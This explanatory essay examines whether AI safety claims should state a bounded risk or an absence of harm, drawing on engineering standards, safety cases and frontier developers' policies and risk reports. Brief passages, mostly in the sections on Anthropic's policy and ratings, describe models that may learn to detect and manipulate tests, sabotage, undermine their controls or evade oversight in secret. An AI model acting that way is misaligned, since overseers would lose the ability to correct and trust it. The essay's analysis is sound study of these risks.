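# Should AI Safety Claims State a Bounded Risk or an Absence of Harm?

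## What a safety claim says

A safety claim is a statement that people can use a system without being harmed, or without too great a risk of harm. Engineers make such claims about bridges, aircraft and nuclear reactors, and AI companies now make them about their models. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rated the risk that its systems would contribute to several kinds of catastrophe, using phrases such as "very low but not negligible". Laws have started to define some of the terms used in these claims. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets specific thresholds for "catastrophic risk", whereas Anthropic uses the term in its plain meaning and addresses the statute in separate documents. Anyone who relies on a safety claim needs to know what the company has promised and what would count as breaking that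 promise.

Suppose a company releases a coding agent, an AI system that writes software and runs it with little supervision. The company could describe the agent's safety in any of these ways:

- The agent will do no harm.
- The agent's risk is acceptable.
- The probability that the agent permanently destroys a customer's data, in a year of work on that customer's own code, is below 1 in 20,000, with 95% confidence.

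"The agent will do no harm" is an absence-of-harm claim. It covers every customer and every year the agent runs, so one lost database makes it false. The company could narrow it to, say, "the agent will never delete a live database", but the claim would still be absolute, and few engineers would sign it. *Is scientific assessment a scientific discipline?*, a reflection paper on the European Food Safety Authority, treats zero risk as a theoretical concept rather than a practical standard.

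An acceptable-risk claim, such as "The agent's risk is acceptable", allows for some harm. If the agent wipes a customer's records, the company can reply that it expected a few such losses and thought the benefits worth them. That reply is convincing only if the company wrote down beforehand how many losses it would accept, a rule that engineers call an acceptance criterion. Anthropic's ratings are also acceptable-risk claims, and its summary gives no figure for "very low". The evaluation group METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report on automated research and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" rating. METR could examine the reasoning behind the rating, but without a figure it is much harder to say what observation would prove the rating itself wrong.

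The sentence about destroyed data is a bounded-risk claim, so a company that makes it concedes that the harm may happen. With 20,000 customers and a true probability at the limit, the company should expect one loss a year, and the chance of at least one is about 63% if losses are independent. A single loss is therefore compatible with the claim, but ten in a year would be almost impossible if the claim were true. The claim covers only destroyed data, not leaked passwords or faulty medical software.

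### The terms

Harm is injury or damage to people, property, institutions or the environment. Its scope is disputed. Habli notes in *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2025) that safety engineers have traditionally focused on physical damage, while some discussions of AI also include discrimination, misinformation and threats to democratic institutions.

A hazard is a condition or behaviour that could lead to harm. A coding agent's permission to delete a live database is a hazard even if the agent never uses it.

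Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Engineers often multiply the two, but this can hide differences that matter. A loss of $2 million with a yearly probability of 1 in 20,000 comes to $100 a year, and so does a guaranteed yearly loss of $100, but few customers would treat them alike. A bounded-risk claim avoids this problem by naming the harm, which fixes its severity, and limiting only the probability. Other writing may use "risk" differently. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) lists several technical senses of the word, including the unwanted event itself and its cause.

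Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. For the coding agent, the safeguards might be backups and a human who approves each deletion. SATW, the Swiss academy of engineering sciences, includes in the term risks that people assessed wrongly and risks that nobody recognised, as well as those people decided to accept.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. All of these terms are harder to apply to frontier models because developers release these models for open-ended use.

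### The parts of a complete claim

A complete claim identifies the system, the use, the harm, the limit, the period, the confidence, and whoever judges the limit acceptable. The sentence about the coding agent has all of these except the judge. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketched a comparable claim for an imaginary frontier model, purely as an illustration. Side by side, with the coding agent's missing part filled in, the two look like this:

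| Part | Coding agent | Sketch by Buhl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| System | The released version, with its safeguards on | A model with one trillion parameters, plus an AI assistant that flags suspected misuse to staff |
| Use | Work on one customer's own code | Open to anyone with a free online account |
| Harm | Permanent destruction of the customer's data | An event that kills 1,000 people or more |
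| Limit | Below 1 in 20,000 | Below 1 in 10 million |
| Period | One year of one customer's use | One year |
| Confidence | 95% | The developer must explain it; no figure |
| Judge of the limit | The customer, in its contract | A board of directors or a regulator, for example |

The system a safety claim covers can be hard to define, because developers keep improving the software around a frontier model after release. A claim may therefore hold only for a limited time. Buhl and colleagues allowed for a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting tools, and required a new argument once the gains exceeded that allowance.

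In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) asks of any safety claim, "safe against what?" A claim answers this by specifying both a use and a harm. In Hansson's example, a bridge's designers are responsible if it collapses. People also climb on the arches, throw things at passing ships and jump to their deaths. Designers are traditionally held responsible for little of this, although they could sometimes prevent it more easily than anyone else. The maker of a coding agent similarly has to decide whether its safety claim covers criminals who use the agent to write malicious software. Either choice may be defensible, but if the claim does not state it, the company and the customer can each assume a different one.

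A safety claim about one harm leaves out the total risk, which still matters to the person who bears it. *Managing Inherent Risk* (2026), a paper on defence systems, explains that the usual engineering definition ties risk to one specific harm, which lets engineers divide a large problem into small ones and treat them separately. If the company lists forty separate harms and shows that each has a yearly probability below 1 in 20,000, the probability that at least one of them happens in a year could still be nearly 1 in 500.

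The period needs a unit of use as well as a length of time. A limit of one in 20,000 per customer per year is demanding, but with a limit of one in 20,000 per task, a customer that runs 20,000 tasks a year could expect to lose its data about once a year.

Confidence describes the evidence. Roughly, "95%" means that the company used a method that would lead it to make this claim at most one time in twenty if the true probability were at or above the limit. That allows for bad luck in the test results, but not for a test environment that differs from customers' machines or a mistake in the analysis. Hansson illustrates the second problem with a shipbuilder who presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The risk analysis puts the probability of sinking so low that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per life saved. Hansson thinks the engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because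 the calculation may be wrong, and if it is, the result is a disaster.

If a safety claim doesn't state confidence separately, the rating has to reflect any doubt. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes an example in *Anthropic Risk Report*. In the August 2026 edition of its report, Anthropic's arguments about misalignment (roughly, a model acting on aims that its developers would reject) pointed to a rating of "very low", but the company chose "low" because its uncertainty had grown. That was the cautious choice, but a reader who sees only the word "low" cannot tell whether the risk is thought to be somewhat larger, or still small but with less certainty.

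The remaining part is the judge, who decides whether the people exposed should put up with the claimed level of risk. This role is easily confused with that of a checker, who assesses whether the evidence supports that level. Three METR researchers checked the misalignment section of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

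### The bound and the judgement

"The probability is below 1 in 20,000" is a statement of fact. Its truth doesn't depend on how anyone feels about lost data, so a company and its fiercest critic could in principle agree on it. Whether that probability is low enough is a value judgement. A hobbyist with a backup might accept 1 in 100, and a hospital might refuse 1 in 20,000, without either being wrong about the agent.

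The modern form of this distinction goes back to William Lowrance's book *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), which grew out of a study for the US National Academy of Sciences. Lowrance held that a thing is safe if people judge its risks acceptable, and he gave "Measuring risk" and "Judging safety" separate chapters. That September, Harold Davis argued in a *Physics Today* editorial, *Public safety* (1976), that scientists and engineers cannot evaluate safety, since "they can only measure or estimate risk". The public or its representatives, he wrote, must then decide whether the risk is acceptable. In *Taking Chances on Risk Assessment*, his 1987 review of a group of articles on risk in the journal *Science*, Lowrance still complained that one of them failed to separate the scientific functions from the social ones.

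The risk limits that societies use look much more like judgements than discoveries. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), the accepted yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people varies by a factor of 100,000 across industries and countries, from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Few regulators appear to have set their figure by systematically comparing costs and benefits. Those who try must weigh the harm against the activity's benefits, decide how much the expense of reducing a risk should count, and decide how many false alarms to accept for each danger they would otherwise miss. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff argued in *Acceptable Risk* (1994) that nobody should settle such questions without considering the technology's benefits and the views of everyone who may be exposed to its risks.

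Considering benefits creates a problem for Lowrance's definition. A mountaineer may reasonably decide that climbing Everest is worth the danger, but that doesn't make the climb safe. If "safe" means "acceptable", a developer can make its model safer just by becoming more hopeful about what the model will achieve, even if the danger stays the same. In its February report, Anthropic judged that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because the work keeps the company in a position to do a number of potentially beneficial things. Someone who doubts those benefits might accept every estimate of risk in the report and still reject that conclusion. This seems a good reason to state the level of risk separately from the case for accepting it, whichever of the two one calls safety.

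A deeper objection is that the "fact" has values in it too. Habli calls risk a social construct, shaped by hard-to-quantify uncertainties such as how users will actually treat a tool. In *Risk*, a guide written for the US National Research Council, Fischhoff warns that the definitions of technical-sounding terms such as "risk" and "benefit" contain hidden ethical values. Both are right about how people choose what to measure. Somebody decided that destroyed data should count as harm and that a customer's wasted afternoon should not. But once the harm, the use and the period are specified, the probability doesn't depend on what anyone wants, and an analyst who dislikes the company should arrive at about the same bound as one who works there. If their bounds differ widely, the evidence is probably too thin to support either, which is useful to know before arguing about whether the risk is acceptable.

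### Safety cases

Even a complete claim needs an argument to support it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil and gas adopted them after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Regulators who ask for a safety case set the goal and let the developer decide how to meet it. They reason that the developer knows the system best and that detailed rules soon become outdated when a technology changes quickly.

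Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Most of the claim is in the objectives, which define "safe enough", and the scope, which sets the conditions under which the claim holds. The arguments are the reasons the evidence is relevant and sufficient. The developer has to reach a conclusion about outcomes and persuade a reader who starts by assuming the system is unsafe, so reporting that it followed the standard or ran the latest tests is not enough. For the coding agent, a record of a million test runs would be evidence, but the company would still have to argue that the runs resemble what customers do.

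Six decades of use show that safety cases are workable, but whether they prevent accidents is uncertain. Habli and colleagues, who favour them, acknowledge that robust evidence of their effectiveness is lacking and that industries adopt them largely because they seem sensible. They also accept that a safety case can become mere paperwork, a danger revealed by the review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006.

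In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute ask developers of frontier models for a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two. Their list of unsolved problems begins with how to specify that claim.

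## How standards bodies and researchers define safety

Most engineering standards define safety as acceptable risk, but they set no numerical limit and leave others to decide how much risk is too much. AI researchers have partly adopted this wording and partly replaced it with definitions based on the absence of harm. They also disagree about which harms count.

### Engineering standards

Many standards take their vocabulary from ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), which two international standards organisations wrote for people who draft standards. It defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". A tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society", and the guide treats "acceptable" as a synonym for "tolerable". The definition has changed little since the first edition, which used "freedom from unacceptable risk of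 harm", a phrase from a 1986 vocabulary.

The drafters wrote that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, when it means protected from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm. They advise standards writers to drop the adjective where they can and name the objective, so that a "safety helmet" becomes a "protective helmet" and a "safe floor-covering" becomes a "slip resistant" one. A coding agent's maker who followed that advice would say that the agent asks before it deletes anything, not that it is safe.

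Guide 51 provides a procedure for reaching tolerable risk. Designers identify the users, the intended use and any misuse likely to result from predictable human behaviour. They list the hazards, estimate the risk from each, and reduce it until it is tolerable. For each hazardous event they should state the acceptable probability and severity, which comes close to a bounded-risk claim. But ISO/IEC offer only considerations for setting the tolerable level, such as society's values, cost-effectiveness, and the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, with no rule for settling conflicts between them. The guide also calls for a review of the level when new technology makes improvements affordable, so an unchanged product can become unsafe.

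Related vocabularies adjust the definition slightly. The *safety* entry in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, covers only risk "to the outside", which excludes damage to the machine itself. For electrical energy storage, the IEC adds that intolerable risk "should be defined case by case".

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. ISO 26262, its counterpart for cars, defines it as "absence of unreasonable risk", where "unreasonable" means unacceptable by society's moral standards. ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electronics, while ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but whose design is not good enough. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, note that compliance with such standards often serves as evidence that a company has met its legal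 duties.

The US military standard MIL-STD-882E defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment, which reads more like an absence of harm than a bounded risk. No fighter aircraft could meet that definition, because its fuel alone is such a condition. In practice, engineers who follow the standard remove the hazards they can and reduce the others, and an official must then decide whether to formally accept the remaining risk.

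The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used an ISO/IEC definition of safety in its AI Risk Management Framework (2023), under which an AI system should not, "under defined conditions", lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. This definition is also absolute, but only within the defined conditions, so a developer can make a safety claim easier to meet by defining those conditions narrowly. NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate.

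Standards written for AI are less settled. ISO and IEC published a technical report on AI and functional safety, TR 5469, in 2024. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting standards to support the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission asked them to cover risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. Engineers have long set limits for injuries, but none of the older standards includes a method for deciding how much discrimination is tolerable.

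### Definitions in AI research

Habli defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". The 1986 wording was "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". Habli is more specific than the standards about who should judge the risk, naming the people affected or representatives they trust, such as regulators. Habli also asks for a degree of confidence.

Definitions of safety that depend on a system's use are difficult to apply to frontier models. Habli observes that developers of general-purpose models often deliberately avoid specifying a purpose, while the companies that deploy them often lack the access to the model and its data needed to estimate the probability of harm.

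Other researchers define safety without mentioning acceptable risk. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines it as avoiding "unintended harmful outcomes to individuals, environments, or institutions". Taken literally, this definition means that a single accident would show a system is not safe. But the paper also describes safe design as "minimizing accidental failures", so it probably treats safety as a matter of degree.

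*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) reports on a meeting of AI experts that Mozilla and Columbia University hosted. It broadly defines safety as "the absence of harm to people or the environment." It also says developers need a threshold of acceptable risk for each use, because people would accept different harms in education than in healthcare. Developers would therefore aim for an absence of harm but claim only that the risk is acceptable.

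*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, records no agreed definition of safety. Participants' suggestions ranged from "bad things do not happen" to constraints such as "an autonomous car never drives above the speed limit". Nobody can test the first until somebody lists the bad things. Engineers can check whether a car obeys the speed limit, but that doesn't show that it won't cause harm, since a car can kill a pedestrian at 20 miles an hour.

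*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines a safe system in its glossary as one that is "unlikely to cause harm", whether through malicious misuse or malfunction. The definition covers only probability and doesn't mention severity or who judges the result. It also doesn't specify a unit of use, such as a conversation or a day. A chatbot whose medical advice injures someone in one conversation in ten million is very unlikely to cause harm in any given conversation, but at 100 million conversations a day it injures about ten people daily.

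*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defines AI safety as a research field rather than a property of systems. It counts a project as AI safety if the project aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Such a project can succeed while the system it works on remains dangerous, because it doesn't have to reduce harm to any particular level. The paper defends this definition against two narrower ones. One limits the field mainly to catastrophes from future systems. The other treats it as a branch of safety engineering, which would exclude much philosophical work and many proposals for governing AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the field's boundary matters because it affects research priorities and whose advice policymakers hear.

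In the table, "absence" marks a definition that, as worded, allows no harm or danger of the stated kind.

| Source | Wording | Form of claim | Scope of harm | Who sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC, Guide 51 | "freedom from risk which is not tolerable" | Acceptable risk | People, property, environment | Society, through its current values |
| IEC 61508 | Freedom from unacceptable risk | Acceptable risk | People, property, environment | Society, through its current values |
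| ISO 26262 | Absence of unreasonable risk | Acceptable risk | People | Society, through its moral standards |
| MIL-STD-882E | Freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury or damage | Absence; acceptable risk in practice | People, equipment, property, environment | An official who accepts the remaining risk |
| NIST | Not endangering people, property or the environment "under defined conditions" | Absence, within the conditions | Life, health, property, environment | Each organisation |
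| Habli | "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI" | Acceptable risk | Mainly physical and psychological; wider harms where relevant | Affected people or their representatives |
| Lin and colleagues | Avoiding "unintended harmful outcomes" | Absence | Individuals, environments, institutions | Nobody named |
| François and colleagues | "the absence of harm to people or the environment" | Absence; acceptable risk in practice | People, environment | Developers, with outside stakeholders |
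| *Science of Safe AI* | From "bad things do not happen" to fixed constraints | Absence | Depends on context | Whoever writes the specification |
| Bengio and colleagues | "being unlikely to cause harm" | Low probability, no figure | Any harm from misuse or malfunction | Nobody named |

None of these definitions contains a number, so none gives a bounded-risk claim by itself. The detailed requirements of IEC 61508 come closest: at the highest safety integrity level, a safety function that operates continuously must average less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. That limits how often one function fails, but an engineer still has to work out how often such a failure would hurt somebody.

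### Which harms count

Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety" has undergone concept creep, the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual expansion of ideas about harm. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, intentional aggression by children against weaker children. It then expanded vertically, to less severe acts such as single incidents, and horizontally, to new settings such as workplaces and the internet.

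Fearnley and Habli start from the engineering tradition of safety, which concentrates on human health, property and the environment. They find that horizontal creep has added systemic injustices, such as biased hiring and damage to democracy, and existential risks, such as humanity losing control of advanced AI. Vertical creep has added milder effects on mental wellbeing, including anxiety and compulsive use of social media. They don't decide whether the expansion is good or bad overall.

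Some critics think the term "AI safety" now covers too much. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine that the US workplace safety agency also had to prevent discrimination and look after laid-off workers. Fearnley and Habli quote both, and warn that the word could become too broad to guide work.

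The opposite complaint is that defining safety by physical harm and visible failure is too narrow. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, considers a job applicant whom an AI system rejects for reasons that track race or gender. The system hasn't crashed or been hacked. The applicant may never learn the reason and so may have nothing to complain about. Deepak P. fears that companies could call such a system safe because its harm is hard to see. Harding and Kirk-Giannini likewise object to drawing a line between social and catastrophic harms, and want people to judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits.

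How much the meaning of "safety" has expanded depends on which definition one starts from. Guide 51 defines harm to people as "injury or damage to the health of people", without the word "physical", and it allows for long-term health effects. A chatbot that causes depression could therefore be unsafe under this 2014 engineering definition. Human extinction also fits the definition, as damage to everyone's health. Including harms that injure nobody, such as unfair treatment or weakened institutions, is a clearer extension.

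Usage can also narrow. Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 edition of their report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition covered. People who write safety cases have not settled the scope. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) says it is unclear which hazardous events a frontier developer should identify, and whether any catastrophe qualifies or only one caused by a scheming superintelligence.

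One compromise is to widen the list of hazards while keeping the traditional list of harms. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) gives an example in which biased output from a language model is the hazard, and rates its severity as critical because the harm "may result in physical or mental injuries to multiple people". Engineers can then analyse bias much as they would a faulty brake. But this approach would miss an applicant who is denied a job because of biased output but is not injured.

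### What a wider scope does to a bound

A bounded-risk claim needs an event that two observers would count in the same way. Data loss is easy to count because a customer's data is either recoverable or lost. Psychological harm is harder to count, and Fearnley and Habli report that current laws don't define it. Damage to democracy doesn't happen at an obvious moment. A company could choose a substitute, such as a five-point fall in a survey of trust in elections, but its critics could reasonably dispute that choice.

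The company also has to show what caused the event. If a database disappears, the company can often tell from the logs whether the coding agent deleted it. But a chatbot user who becomes depressed might have become depressed anyway. Suppose that 5% of users become depressed in a year, compared with 4.9% of similar people who don't use the chatbot. The chatbot then adds one case per 1,000 users to the 49 that would have occurred without it. A small difference between the two groups, such as in age or income, could hide that effect or create a false one.

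Milder harms are usually more common, so a single limit cannot suit every harm. A yearly probability of 1 in 20,000 might be reasonable for destroyed data, but it would be far too strict for an hour of frustration and perhaps too lax for a death. Each degree of severity needs its own limit, and someone has to justify each one. If a company also wants to keep the chance that any of forty listed harms occurs below 1 in 20,000, the simplest way is to divide that total equally, which gives each harm a limit of 1 in 800,000.

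Widening the group that a claim protects causes similar trouble. François and colleagues give the example of car safety standards, which can protect only the driver or also children in the back seat and pedestrians. One could also ask whether they should cover air pollution. A design that appeals to buyers, such as a larger vehicle, can endanger other road users. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses every medical question gives less bad advice, but it also fails to tell some users that they need a doctor. A company that bounds only the harm from bad advice can meet its limit by increasing the harm from refusals.

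These problems are a reason to make several narrow claims instead of one broad one, but not to ignore the wider harms. Fearnley and Habli suggest that a broader concept of safety could improve safety cases by leading developers to specify which harms they address and why. A developer could put an upper limit on the probability that its system destroys data, describe its evidence on discrimination without giving a number, and state that it makes no claim about elections. Readers would then know which harms its safety claims don't cover.

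### Safety or security?

Frontier AI developers publish safety frameworks in which they set capability thresholds and promise stronger safeguards once a model crosses them. Singhal (2026) argues in *The Conscience Fallacy* that these frameworks deliver something closer to security than to safety.

The argument starts from Guide 51, where safety means freedom from risk that society does not tolerate. Security in computing often means enforcing a policy. The owner of a system divides its possible states into authorised and unauthorised ones, and a breach is any entry into an unauthorised state. Singhal draws three contrasts between the two:

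- **Reference:** society decides which risks are tolerable, whereas the owner writes a security policy.
- **Scope:** safety depends on the whole system, including its users, whereas security often protects a boundary around one component.
- **End state:** safety work can stop once the remaining risk is tolerable, whereas defence against an adaptive attacker has no such natural stopping point.

On each count, Singhal places the frameworks closer to security. Developers choose the thresholds, test the model and judge whether their own safeguards are good enough. Meta, for example, commits to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but Meta decides what is acceptable. Singhal compares this to a gun in a locked safe. The gun is secure if only its owner can open the safe, but whether people get shot also depends on laws, training and norms. Similarly, a developer could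 follow its framework exactly while use of the model still exposed people to intolerable risk.

The first contrast identifies a real weakness, but it doesn't turn safety into security. Guide 51 allows for manufacturers who assess the risks of hazards they have identified, and ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk. A pacemaker company that does this is still making a safety claim, even though it has a stake in the result of its own assessment.

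Singhal's alternative judge, society, is also hard to consult. Guide 51 refers to society's values without explaining how to measure them, and the guide's own authority comes from a vote of national standards bodies. Until some institution sets a risk limit for frontier models, even an independent assessor cannot show that a model meets it. Habli's proposal to involve regulators and affected people would at least identify whom to consult.

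The second contrast fits capability thresholds better than it fits some other claims developers now publish. For example, Anthropic's February ratings of catastrophic risk are claims about the world outside the model. Singhal accepts that frameworks already assess deployment risk and residual harm, but returns to the first contrast by replying that the developer still selects the risks and judges its own safeguards.

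The third point adds little. Guide 51 calls for regularly reviewing what is tolerable, and Singhal acknowledges that safety must be reassessed as conditions change. A security team can also decide in advance how much protection is enough.

Researchers define "security" differently. Lin and colleagues separate safety from security by intent, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering deliberate attacks. Under this division, a criminal who tricks a model into writing malicious software is a security problem, and a model that undermines its controls because its training went wrong is a safety problem. Singhal's argument puts both under security, while the glossary by Bengio and colleagues puts both under safety. Singhal describes the division by intent as consistent with the three contrasts, but the two approaches classify misaligned models differently, and these models are one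 of the frameworks' main concerns.

Singhal's most useful point is that a model that stays within its developer's boundaries may still pose an intolerable risk, just as a car driven within the speed limit may still kill someone. To claim safety, a developer has to show how staying within the boundaries relates to the probability of a stated harm. Singhal grants that the boundaries can help, for example by restricting a model's access to dangerous tools, but leaves open how well the frameworks work in practice.

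## What AI developers and AI laws promise

Developers of frontier models mostly promise acceptable risk, and they decide for themselves what is acceptable. Laws in Europe, California and New York build on these promises by requiring developers to write down their rules, follow them and describe them honestly. None sets a maximum probability of harm.

### Anthropic's policy

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeated the company's September 2023 promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would "keep risks below acceptable levels". The policy set capability thresholds that triggered stronger safeguards. One was the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree build and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic would also apply the stronger safeguards if it could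 not show that a model fell well short of a threshold. If even temporary safeguards proved inadequate, it would withdraw the model from customers or, where the danger was theft, delete the model's weights (the numbers that training produces).

Anthropic gave no figure for "acceptable". In practice, the word meant whatever level of risk the listed safeguards achieved. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, judged whether the company had reached that level. For models that needed its stronger deployment safeguards, Anthropic did have to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating within the accepted range of risk, a requirement that resembled an acceptance criterion.

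Earlier versions contained more numbers. Until October 2024, Anthropic's tests were supposed to establish a sixfold margin of scale between a current model and a dangerous one. The company dropped the figure because the science of testing was too immature to predict the right margin confidently. In its notes on that change, Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one domain had never been designed to establish the margin.

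Anthropic changed its promise when it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.4 of the policy (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It states the required level of safety mainly in the recommendations, as a "strong argument" that a developer should be able to make.

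That argument depends on the danger. For known types of chemical and biological weapons, a developer should argue that using or stealing the model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This limits the increase in probability but does not quantify "significant". For misaligned models, a developer should argue that its systems "will not carry out sabotage" that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Taken literally, this is an absence-of-harm claim, though the developer needs only a strong argument for it, not proof.

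Anthropic expects to meet both standards but declines to guarantee it, since attackers adapt and models may learn to detect and manipulate tests. For AI that could automate AI research, it says it cannot unilaterally guarantee any level of safety. Its plans for that stage mostly describe work it will do, such as ambitious security projects and keeping complete logs of critical development activity. An inspector could check whether the logs exist, but the company makes no promise about how much they would reduce the probability of a catastrophe.

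No one has defined what counts as a strong argument. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and suggests that third parties should eventually judge. For now, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if a report on a model past the automated-research threshold omits information that matters for judging the risk, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for one. A yearly outside audit checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe.

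In return, the new policy requires more disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that assesses the absolute risk remaining after its safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, welcomes the added transparency but notes that it still depends largely on Anthropic's own reporting.

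Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard it is to fix a limit in advance. In version 2.2, Anthropic defined the higher threshold as two years of average progress in one year. It estimated this as a thousandfold increase in effective training compute, which combines computing power with better methods. In April 2026 it clarified that the replacement threshold meant a doubling of progress in AI capabilities, not of researchers' productivity. In July it added that AI merely offsetting a slowdown from other causes would not cross the threshold. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Mowshowitz now takes such thresholds seriously but not literally, and expects a developer to change one if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

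Then, on November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the decision rested on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the definition covers progress the company expects as well as progress it has observed. But several of Anthropic's duties apply only to a model that crosses the threshold, so it matters whether a forecast about the whole company counts as crossing it.

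### How Anthropic words its ratings

The August 2026 Risk Report rates three dangers. It rates the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings "low", compared with "very low" in the February report. The risk from automated research is also "low", with less confidence than before, and the risk from chemical and biological weapons is low but not negligible. In an April report on its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic had rated the misalignment risk very low, but higher than for earlier models. These ratings show how the risks compare over time, but not how large any of them is. Mowshowitz points out that nobody has strictly defined "very low", "low" and "medium", and reports that in August Anthropic also retroactively changed one of its February ratings from "very low" to "low".

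Behind the misalignment rating is an argument with a mathematical form. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains it. Anthropic defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm to expect from misaligned behaviour after safeguards have done their work. It divides most of this risk among three sources: misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that appears across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each source,

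risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop.

Anthropic then rates the terms in words rather than numbers. It gives known misalignment a high probability, because it has seen examples, but rates both the expected harm and the share that escapes the safeguards as low. It gives unknown widespread misalignment a very low probability and rates the share that escapes as "somewhat low", but does not rate the expected harm.

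Words like "low" cannot be multiplied. Suppose a problem is certain to occur and both of the other terms are "low", with harm measured as a fraction of a full catastrophe. If "low" means one in ten, the product is one in 100. If it means one in a thousand, the product is one in a million. Two readers could therefore agree with every line of the argument and reach conclusions that differ by a factor of 10,000. The formula is still useful because critics can use it to identify which term they dispute. Many of the claims depend on the assumption that the models are unlikely to be able to evade oversight in secret. If that is wrong, the lack of observed sabotage is much weaker evidence.

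Anthropic does use numbers elsewhere in the report. According to Mowshowitz, it estimates that each threat actor has a 1–10% chance of attempting to develop a new kind of biological weapon, that each attempt has a 1–10% chance of success, and that a successful weapon has a 5–20% chance of being used per decade. Mowshowitz thinks several of these figures are too low. Disagreeing about figures is more productive than disagreeing about the word "low", but Anthropic sets no maximum risk to compare its estimates with.

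A risk rating that states no maximum can also stay the same after a safeguard fails. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, for eleven months ending in April 2026, filters meant to stop the models from helping to build biological weapons did not run on conversations with about 50,000 outside workers. Anthropic disclosed this in the same report that rated the biological risk low. The rating may well be right, since few contractors want to build weapons. But the failure did not clearly contradict it, though it would have broken a promise to run the filters on every conversation.

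### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it is released. A model with "Critical" capability must also have them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI quantifies severe harm, but not how small the risk of it must be to count as "sufficiently" minimized.

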